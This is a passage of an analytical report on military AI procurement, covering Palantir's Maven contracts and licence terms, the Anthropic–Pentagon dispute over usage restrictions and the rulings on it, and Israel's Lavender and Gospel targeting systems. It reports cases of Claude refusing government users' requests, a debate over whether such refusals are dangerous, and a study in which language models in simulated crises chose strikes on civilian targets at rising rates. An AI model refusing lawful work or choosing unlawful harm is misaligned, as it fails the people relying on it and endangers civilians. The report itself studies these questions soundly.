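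The government also gives up some control when it buys a commercial product. Ralph White, a procurement lawyer at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told MuckRock that the government generally doesn't ask about manufacturing costs or profits when it buys a commercially available item, "like an electric fan". Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, explain that suppliers of commercial products need not give the government certified cost and pricing data, and that the Pentagon has applied this exemption to Maven licences. They accept that MSS resembles software Palantir sells to businesses for managing supply chains. But few businesses need to handle classified material, so commercial prices are a weak guide to what the military version should cost. The report does not show that Palantir has overcharged, but officials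 would find overcharging hard to detect without certified data.

### Ceilings, requests and spending

The U.S. Army (2025) announced that its agreement would replace 75 contracts, 15 held directly by Palantir and 60 related ones. Other defence agencies can also use the agreement. The award notice, reprinted in EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir’s Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025), records a single bid. This is expected when a contract is for one company's products, so any real competition had to take place earlier, when each office first chose Palantir. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) reports that the Army had cancelled a separate $10 billion competition for software development four months before the deal.

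The $10 billion is a ceiling, the most that the government may order under the contract. A budget request is a sum that the president asks Congress to provide. Neither is money spent. The main figures for Maven are these:

| Period | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling of the Pentagon's five-year Maven contract |
| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | New ceiling of the same contract, through 2029 |
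| July 2025 | $10 billion | Ceiling of the Army agreement, for all Palantir products |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending on Mission Command Applications, the budget programme that pays for MSS licences |
| Fiscal 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending on the same programme |
| Fiscal 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request for the same programme, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS |
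| Fiscal 2027 | $2.3 billion | Request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network together |

Most of these figures come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The last comes from *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Joint Fires Network is a separate programme that gives senior commanders a shared picture of targets and helps them allocate weapons across the services, according to HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*. The two requests for 2027 both include MSS, so adding them together would count it twice.

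Press reports often confuse these sums. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives the $1.3 billion ceiling in the article but puts the investment at $13 billion in the headline. The Pentagon wants the $2.3 billion for 2027 alone, but ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads it over five years. In each of the following four years, the Pentagon plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion just for Mission Command Applications.

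Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's total defence revenue at $903 million in fiscal 2025. The 2027 request for access to MSS is well above that, and above the entire $1.3 billion ceiling of the earlier Maven contract. If Palantir received $1.5 billion a year for MSS for five years, the $7.5 billion total would be three quarters of the Army agreement's $10 billion ceiling. Army officials describe that ceiling as room for growth that they may never use, which was a fair description in 2025 but is less so now.

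### How a contract divides control

The Army's announcement covers price and duration but not who may modify the software. Those terms usually start from Palantir's standard licence for US public-sector customers. An individual order overrides that licence where the two conflict, so the Army may have negotiated better terms.

Palantir's standard licence lets the customer run the software for a fixed period, and only for the purposes, configurations and modules named in the order. Palantir owns the software and every update. Customers may not alter the software or try to discover its source code, but they may adapt templates and configuration files as needed for their own use. Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, the military generally accepts a supplier's ordinary licence when it buys commercial software. The 2018 judgment therefore affects control as well as price, because the more the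 military buys as commercial, the more often it starts from the supplier's terms.

The customer keeps its data, including the results of any analysis. Palantir may collect statistics on how customers use its products and, after removing anything that identifies a person, use them to improve those products.

Rights in the data model are less clear. A data model, or ontology, defines the kinds of things a system can hold and how they relate. For instance, it might define a launcher as a vehicle that belongs to a unit. In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, Kamien (2026) argues that suppliers own these definitions, which leaves software engineers to decide what counts as a threat. He adds that most senior leaders wrongly assume the categories follow published doctrine. Kamien discloses that he runs a company that sells intelligence software, and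 he quotes no contract clause to support his claim about ownership. Palantir says it continually modifies its defence data layer "alongside the Services". That suggests joint work, but it doesn't show who decides when the company and the services disagree.

Interfaces, the channels through which programs exchange data, are more open. Customers may write software that connects to Palantir's interfaces, but they need written approval to distribute it and may not use Palantir's products to help build a competing product. US law also requires modular designs with open interfaces in major defence programmes. Kamien calls this a genuine advance but points out that two systems can exchange records perfectly even when "readiness" means something different in each.

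The right to retrain a model depends on who supplied it. The standard licence treats any model Palantir provides as part of its software, so the customer may not modify it, while Palantir may issue updates at its own discretion. An update could therefore change what analysts see even if no one in the military asked for it. NGA, which manages Maven's main vision models, can have them retrained. MeriTalk (2025) reported that NGA had accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven programme, against criteria for accuracy, reliability and security.

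Customers have narrow audit rights, and the licence bars them from running benchmark tests. Read literally, the ban could cover the test a buyer most needs, which is how often the system mistakes a crane for a launcher. Suppliers usually write such clauses to prevent unflattering comparisons with rivals, and the Army could override this one in an order. The liability terms matter more if something goes wrong. Palantir guarantees no results, the customer alone is liable for the conclusions it draws from its data, and for most claims Palantir owes at most the previous twelve months' fees. If a badly designed screen contributed to a strike on a crane, the US government could recover little from Palantir.

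The government can end the licence without giving a reason. Access then stops at once, but on request Palantir makes the customer's data available for 30 days before deleting it or making it inaccessible. Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, said in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) that the Army could leave "without any repercussions" once it had spent a guaranteed minimum, which she did not disclose. She was talking about payments, but a force that left would also have to reconnect its data sources, rebuild its alert rules and retrain more than 100,000 users. Palantir's commercial cloud terms treat code written by customers as the customers' content, so the military may be entitled to keep the functions its staff have written. Any functions built with Palantir's tools would probably need rewriting to run elsewhere.

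### A unit asks for a change

Suppose the software keeps labelling cranes as missile launchers for an intelligence unit near a port. The unit wants to raise the threshold for "launcher" from 0.6 to 0.8 and add a category for mobile cranes. How NGA, Palantir and CDAO divide the work suggests roughly how each request would proceed.

If the screen shows scores and has a filter, the unit can hide every detection below 0.8 the same afternoon without a contract amendment. But neighbouring units will still see those detections, and a program that counts launchers in the stored data may still include them. To raise the threshold at its source, the unit would have to persuade whoever controls it, probably NGA, which must also consider commands that worry more about missing a launcher than about a false alarm. If the screen has no filter, Palantir has to add one, and contracting staff have to check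 whether an existing order covers the work.

Adding cranes as a new category would involve at least three organisations besides the unit and probably take months. Someone has to collect and label pictures of cranes. Toh and Ayoub report that NGA has a labelling contract with Enabled Intelligence worth up to $700 million. The model's supplier then retrains the model, and NGA tests it again, because adding a category can change the scores for all the others. Palantir, or another developer with access, adds a crane type to the data model and a symbol to the map.

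An impatient sergeant could use Maven's tool for user-built functions to relabel any "launcher" within 200 metres of a dock as a probable crane. The rule might work by the evening, but it would also hide a real launcher that an enemy had parked beside the dock, and an investigator might never learn that the rule existed. This is the easiest change for the unit to make, and it gets the least testing.

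### Other transaction agreements

The Army's agreement with Palantir is an ordinary fixed-price contract. The Pentagon acquires much other military AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside most federal procurement rules. Congress created them in 1989 so that universities and other organisations unused to military contracting could build prototypes. Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO totals that Toh and Ayoub cite. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google received such agreements in 2025, worth up to $800 million in total.

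Suppliers under these agreements don't have to certify their costs, the usual competition laws don't apply, and companies have more freedom to keep the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop. The exemptions were meant for newcomers, but most of the money has gone to large traditional contractors because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" supplier is broad. Cameron Stanley of CDAO said in September 2026 that the agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time for choosing a supplier from months to "single-digit days", ExecutiveGov reported. Suppliers can submit short videos instead of long written proposals.

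The Army's augmented-reality headset shows the risk. In 2021 Microsoft received an agreement for it worth up to $22 billion. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the device. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and that year a congressman disclosed that most soldiers testing the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Ordinary contracts also fail, so the case doesn't prove that the type of agreement was to blame. But a slower process gives officials more time to notice such omissions.

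### The critics' case

Critics worry most about dependence on one supplier. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if MSS became the military's single platform for command and control, "That would lock them in for a decade." Some possible competitors already rely on Palantir. Toh and Ayoub report that the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI use Palantir for key components and that Anthropic has supplied its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the term "epistemic delegation" for another kind of dependence, in which a private system partly determines the knowledge that makes a military decision appear reasonable. The evidence for dependence is strong, and the number of MSS users alone would make the system hard to replace quickly.

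Venture capital links several of the companies. Peter Thiel chairs Palantir's board, and his firm Founders Fund was an early investor in Anduril, which makes military drones and software. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, also invested early in Anduril and runs a fund that backs military AI start-ups. In February 2026 Palantir's market value was $324 billion, about 360 times its defence revenue. That ratio exaggerates how high the share price is relative to sales, because Palantir has other customers too, but investors who pay that much are counting on rapid growth and have a reason to want military spending on AI to rise.

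Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2020. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, spent $11.7 million. Relative to defence revenue, Palantir spent roughly thirty times as much as Lockheed Martin, although some of its lobbying presumably concerned its civilian business.

People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and has said he will stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances. About a month before the Army signed its agreement with Palantir, it commissioned the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, and three other technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they have no part in its contracts. NGA's former director moved in the other direction, joining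 the satellite company Satellogic. These moves create conflicts of interest, but there is no evidence that any of them decided a contract. The timing also counts against the suspicion that the commissions led to the Palantir agreement. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said in DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices* that work on the agreement had begun the previous November, months before the executives were commissioned.

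### The reply from Palantir and the Pentagon

There are good reasons to prefer Palantir's software to DCGS-A, the ageing system that came before it. By 2015 military staff had filed three formal requests for Palantir's platform. The company told the Army that Marine intelligence had 25 deployments of its software and more than 15,000 accounts at peak use. In 2026 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University said that MSS was growing "because people like it", DefenseScoop reported. These reasons give less support for leaving the data model to the company. DCGS-A was itself a mixture of commercial, government and open-source software, so its troubles don't show that the military can't manage its own definitions.

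Army officials also expect to save money by buying in bulk at a discount and by buying directly, which avoids the mark-up that other contractors add. The U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* estimates that its initial enterprise contracts, including Palantir's, could save up to $5.3 billion over their life. Moyer said the new approach would also show the Army where it was buying the same software through subcontractors, which it couldn't always see before. That would improve oversight, because an office can't ask who configured a program it doesn't know it uses.

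Officials answer the charge of dependence by saying that the Army can buy item by item and that competition for future programmes will continue. Other companies lead comparable work. The U.S. Army reports that teams under Anduril and Lockheed Martin have been testing prototypes of its next command-and-control system. Individual models are also easier to replace than the platform that displays their results. Palantir maintains that customers decide how its system works. Polly Scully, its UK defence lead, told Janes in May 2026 that the system was "adaptable to the requirement of the military".

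Suppliers also argue that ownership of software and dependence on a supplier are separate problems, so companies shouldn't have to surrender their intellectual property to solve the second. An article in War on the Rocks sets out this argument, and the port example largely supports it. The unit needs the right to see and change the threshold, add a type to the data model, test the result, and take its own rules along if the military moves to another system. It doesn't need Palantir's source code for any of this. The Army could secure all of these rights in an order while Palantir kept its code, for much less than the price of buying the software outright.

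### The procurement provisions of the 2027 bill

Congress has proposed changes to several of these terms in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions as they stood in July. Both would make government purpose rights the default. These rights let the government use and modify software for its own purposes and let other contractors do so on its behalf. The Senate version covers only noncommercial products, so it would not apply to MSS as long as the Pentagon buys it as a commercial product. The House version covers all software under a contract "unless otherwise proven". Palantir would probably contest that default, since its standard licence already states that it developed its products entirely at private expense.

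Both versions would also give the military more freedom to reverse-engineer what it buys. The House version would create an ombudsman whom the parties could voluntarily consult in intellectual property disputes. The Senate version would require the Pentagon to report other transaction agreements publicly in the same way as ordinary contracts. This would make the agreements less secret but keep their exemptions on cost data and competition.

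The Senate committee's bill would require the department to buy AI and cloud services through a competitive process that gives priority to technology from several suppliers and to systems that work together, according to the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sponsored the provision with Senator Schmitt. The bill would also forbid contractors to train commercial products on the department's information.

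Much would depend on what counts as the department's information. A record of which detections analysts rejected is valuable for training, and a supplier might describe it as usage statistics, which Palantir's standard licence lets the company use to improve its products. The Pentagon also wants some training on its data. NGA's director said in 2025 that the agency was starting to train the best industry models on its own reports. Contracting officers would have to make sure that the effects of this training did not carry over into the version the supplier sells to everyone else.

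## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier may limit what its model does

An outside supplier, rather than the Pentagon or Palantir, provides the language model that reads reports inside MSS. Until 2026 the main supplier was Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Its terms forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon tried to shut the company out of defence work, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could.

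Anthropic's two conditions are usage restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a model. A supplier can write such restrictions into a contract or train them into the model, and the difference is important in this dispute.

### Training, instructions and contracts

A developer sets most of a language model's behaviour in training. The model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, including examples of requests it should decline. The results are stored in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can adjust the way an official might adjust a threshold.

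Whoever builds a product on the model adds system instructions, which are text that the software puts before each user's question. In MSS, the builder would usually be Palantir or a unit using its tools. If an analyst asks for a summary of every report on the vehicle on the forest road, the instructions might tell the model to list other things the vehicle could be, such as a crane, or to give only the most likely answer. Anyone with access can rewrite the instructions in minutes, but a model that has learned in training to refuse a task may still refuse it regardless of the instructions.

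A contract can limit how people may use a model, but it does not change the model itself. If the contract forbids attacks without a human decision, an officer who lets the model fire by itself breaks the contract, but nothing in the software prevents this.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains which of these controls applied to Claude. Anthropic trains the commercial version to follow human intentions, runs monitors that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. The military used a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitor could only record a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Lin calls the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Because Anthropic could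 not see the prompts or the scores, it would have learned of a breach only if somebody had told it.

### How Claude came to run inside the Maven Smart System

MSS runs on classified networks, where few language models are available. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude to those networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first developer of leading models to work there. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Its security agency granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

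Both restrictions applied throughout. The military usage policy was otherwise looser than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Claude could therefore summarise reports on the vehicle and suggest what to do about it, as long as a person decided on the attack. Because the military received Claude through other companies' platforms, those companies had also agreed to the policy. Lin found no sign that the department had regarded Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the end of February 2026.

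### The "any lawful use" order

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, another of its AI platforms, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

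On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the order also implied a review of the department's own earlier restraints. Many limits on military AI, including Directive 3000.09's requirement of appropriate human judgment, are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" also accepts uses that become permissible later.

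Two incidents made the talks worse. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the restrictions if the department called the company in real time. He later described this as Anthropic claiming a role in approving operational decisions. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and the department took the question as a challenge. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

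Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the armed forces could not do without Claude, although the first implied that it was a danger to them.

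Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The next day the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the campaign against Iran.

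### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Before this dispute, Lawfare could find only one publicly reported use of either. Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 law on sensitive defence systems | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 2 to 1 |
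| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
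| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Lin held that § 3252 deals with covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract.

The government's technical argument had also narrowed by then. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to delivered models, government lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin replied that the department tests every new version and decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

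She also found procedural faults. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. The law also requires the department to tell Congress which milder measures it considered, but its notices did not include this.

Much of Lin's evidence of retaliation came from the officials' own words. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth accused the company of arrogance in his announcement, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin concluded that the government had punished protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand. Government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president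 had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling protects a supplier from punishment for what it says, but leaves the department free to buy from someone else.

The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different approach in April, when it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

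Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas started from Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he found such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a definition that Anthropic later quoted back to the court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, training a model to decline a task is manipulation whatever the supplier's motive, and the department could reasonably fear more of it. Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic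 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Katsas also accepted that a "clean break" was better than a slow review of every system that used Claude. According to the National Law Review, he doubted that the label had done much damage, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. He found no retaliation, because the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused a term the department considered essential. He thought a hearing after the exclusion was enough, given the need for speed.

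Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike.

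Both readings have support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010, which suggests that it wanted a broader law. But I think the dissent's best point is that if "manipulate" covers innocent changes, the word "maliciously" adds almost nothing, because a supplier who added an unwanted function in good faith would be covered anyway.

 

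The majority's reading is broad. The National Law Review's lawyers point out that a company able to cut off access for non-payment, or even to send out updates, could now count as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of computer and communications companies, objects to the uncertainty this creates for contractors. A supplier that trains a vision model to ignore cranes also "arranges" what the product does. The ruling gives officials wide discretion, but the secretary must still find a risk to national security before excluding a supplier.

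The two courts also considered different controls. The dispute began over restrictions in the contract, which could not make Claude refuse anything, but Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. Lin describes one set of refusals, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. If the appeals court had such episodes in mind, they are weak evidence about Claude Gov.

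Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are compatible on the wording of the two laws but hard to reconcile on the government's motive. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the most hostile language.

### The case since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive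 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels.

A settlement looks unlikely for now. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". But Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

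### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, have agreed, as Google has, to supply their technology on classified networks, according to CSIS. Hegseth's January order applies to every contract for AI services, so these agreements presumably allow any lawful use. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

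OpenAI's agreement with the department, announced on 27 February within hours of the break with Anthropic, may also include a "safety layer". Amodei mentioned this layer in an internal memo that the press later published, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won business his company had lost, so his remark is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

If the layer is software that blocks some requests, it is a stronger control than Anthropic's contract terms, because it can act on each prompt. Under Katsas's reading of "manipulate", the layer would also be easier to call a supply chain risk. If the department does tolerate such a layer, that would suggest it objected less to technical limits than to a supplier insisting on its own terms.

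Not all of the companies' staff share their employers' position. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Whether changing the model changes conduct

Replacing Claude would matter less if all language models behaved alike in military settings. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The models played nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Each turn, they chose actions from a fixed list that included strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets (such as power stations that serve both soldiers and civilians). Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use targets and gave the strikes a simulated value for civilian casualties.

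All three models attacked civilian objects, which the principle of distinction forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The gap between models was large:

| | LLaMA 3.1 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 0.90 |
| Mean simulated civilian casualty value | 28.4 | 17.6 |

If Drinkall divided the simulations equally, LLaMA chose about 104 civilian strikes in 30 crises and Gemini chose about 27. The models also became more tolerant of harm as a crisis went on, with the mean casualty value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that stopped after the first few turns would not have shown this increase.

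Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The evidence supports this conclusion for the models and scenarios tested. It can't show how often MSS would propose an unlawful strike, because the models were ordinary public versions, no analyst or lawyer reviewed their choices, and newer models have since replaced them. The test also left out Claude and Grok. Still, an official who swaps one model for another in MSS may change which options a commander sees, even if the screen and the system instructions stay the same. The replacement needs the same tests as a new vision model, including long scenarios.

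### Who should decide

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government before the D.C. Circuit panel. The institute's Joel Thayer objects in a statement to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations". Katsas likewise left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

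This argument is persuasive against a supplier that wants to approve uses one at a time. If the department had accepted the arrangement Michael described, officers might have had to phone a company during an operation. The argument is less persuasive against a limit that both sides know in advance, because the government can refuse the limit and buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. Buying elsewhere was slow mainly because the Pentagon had relied on a single supplier for its classified networks.

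Officials have also described the restrictions as broader than they were. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. By the end of the negotiations, according to Lin, only the two restrictions were in dispute, and Claude had been running inside MSS, a tool for managing battles.

The Pentagon's second argument, that refusals during operations are dangerous, is stronger. If an analyst asks whether the vehicle on the forest road is about to launch and the model declines to discuss weapons, people could die because of the delay. But such a refusal comes from training, and an "any lawful use" clause does not remove it. The department's best protection is to test the model on the requests its staff will make, though testing cannot cover every wording for any supplier's model. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May,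 as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description also applies to OpenAI's and Google's models.

Anthropic defends its two restrictions on different grounds. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and Drinkall's results partly support Amodei's claim, since the models there chose strikes with no human check. The claim could stop being true as models improve. Lin's order describes how the department tests Claude but gives none of the scores an outsider would need to judge Claude's reliability.

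The restriction would also have left much of the risk in place, because an analyst who approved Claude's suggestions without really checking them would have complied with it.

On surveillance, Anthropic's argument is mostly about law. Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. Better models make this problem worse, so the argument will not become obsolete in the same way. But it rests on a political judgement that a company has no special authority to make for the country.

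Like any seller, a company has the right to state its terms. Palantir's standard licence also restricts its customers, but the Pentagon has not called that a supply chain risk, presumably because those terms protect Palantir's business, whereas Anthropic's ruled out particular missions.

### The argument for legislation

Neither side's position gives Congress much of a role. Deeks has proposed a statute on high-risk uses of national security AI, and Patel considers AI companies unlikely guardians of the public interest. Both views count against leaving the matter to a supplier or to the Pentagon alone. Anthropic's restrictions applied only to users of its own model and lost their effect once the military switched to another. The Pentagon's policies apply to every model, but a secretary can change them with a memo, as Hegseth did in January. A statute would bind all suppliers and later secretaries,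 and members of Congress would have to defend it in public.

Legislation would be slower, and Congress might write definitions that soon went out of date. A law would also have to define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" more exactly than a contract between two willing parties needs to. Liang reports that unease over the Pentagon's changes prompted several Senate bills in 2026. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

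## Lavender and the Gospel: thresholds set by officers in Gaza

The Israeli military built its two best-known targeting systems itself, so no outside company decided what they could be used for, the way Anthropic tried to with Claude. Both became widely known during the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing nearly 1,200 people and kidnapping about 240. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, according to intelligence officers who used it, rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says Lavender is only a database.

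*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, gives the fullest account of how officers configured the system. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with targeting software during the war.

### How the two systems work

The IDF (2024) first used the Gospel in operations in 2021. It says the software combines data from separate sources and points an analyst to physical objects that may have a military link to an armed group. The Gospel's main user is a targeting directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts. RUSI, a defence think tank in London, says the directorate's sources include drone footage, intercepted communications and data on the movements of individuals and groups. Fire Factory, a system for planning airstrikes, was first used in combat also in 2021,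 according to the IEMed (2025) yearbook, from a Mediterranean policy institute.

Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence described Israel's target categories in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023). One category, "power targets", included high-rise blocks and public buildings. A source who had worked on earlier offensives recalled orders to look for towers in which half a floor could be attributed to Hamas. The IDF spokesperson said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets, and that the sites contained headquarters and other military assets. A rule about how much of a building must belong to an armed group can therefore add hundreds of targets, regardless of which software finds them.

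Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, developed Lavender, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Abraham's sources say that the software learned which characteristics known members of the two groups shared, then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. It gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

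Three people familiar with the systems later gave The Washington Post a similar account. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of it, Lavender dates from 2020, and a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed address or phone number. People fleeing a war often change both. By late November 2023 the fighting had driven about 1.7 million people in Gaza from their homes, and families were losing phones or passing them on. Unless Unit 8200 corrected for this, a model trained on peacetime data would have rated many displaced civilians as more suspicious than before.

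### Who counts as a member

A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples included civil defence workers, and the team also used data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Under the law of armed conflict, police officers and rescue workers are normally civilians unless they take part in the fighting or belong to the armed forces.

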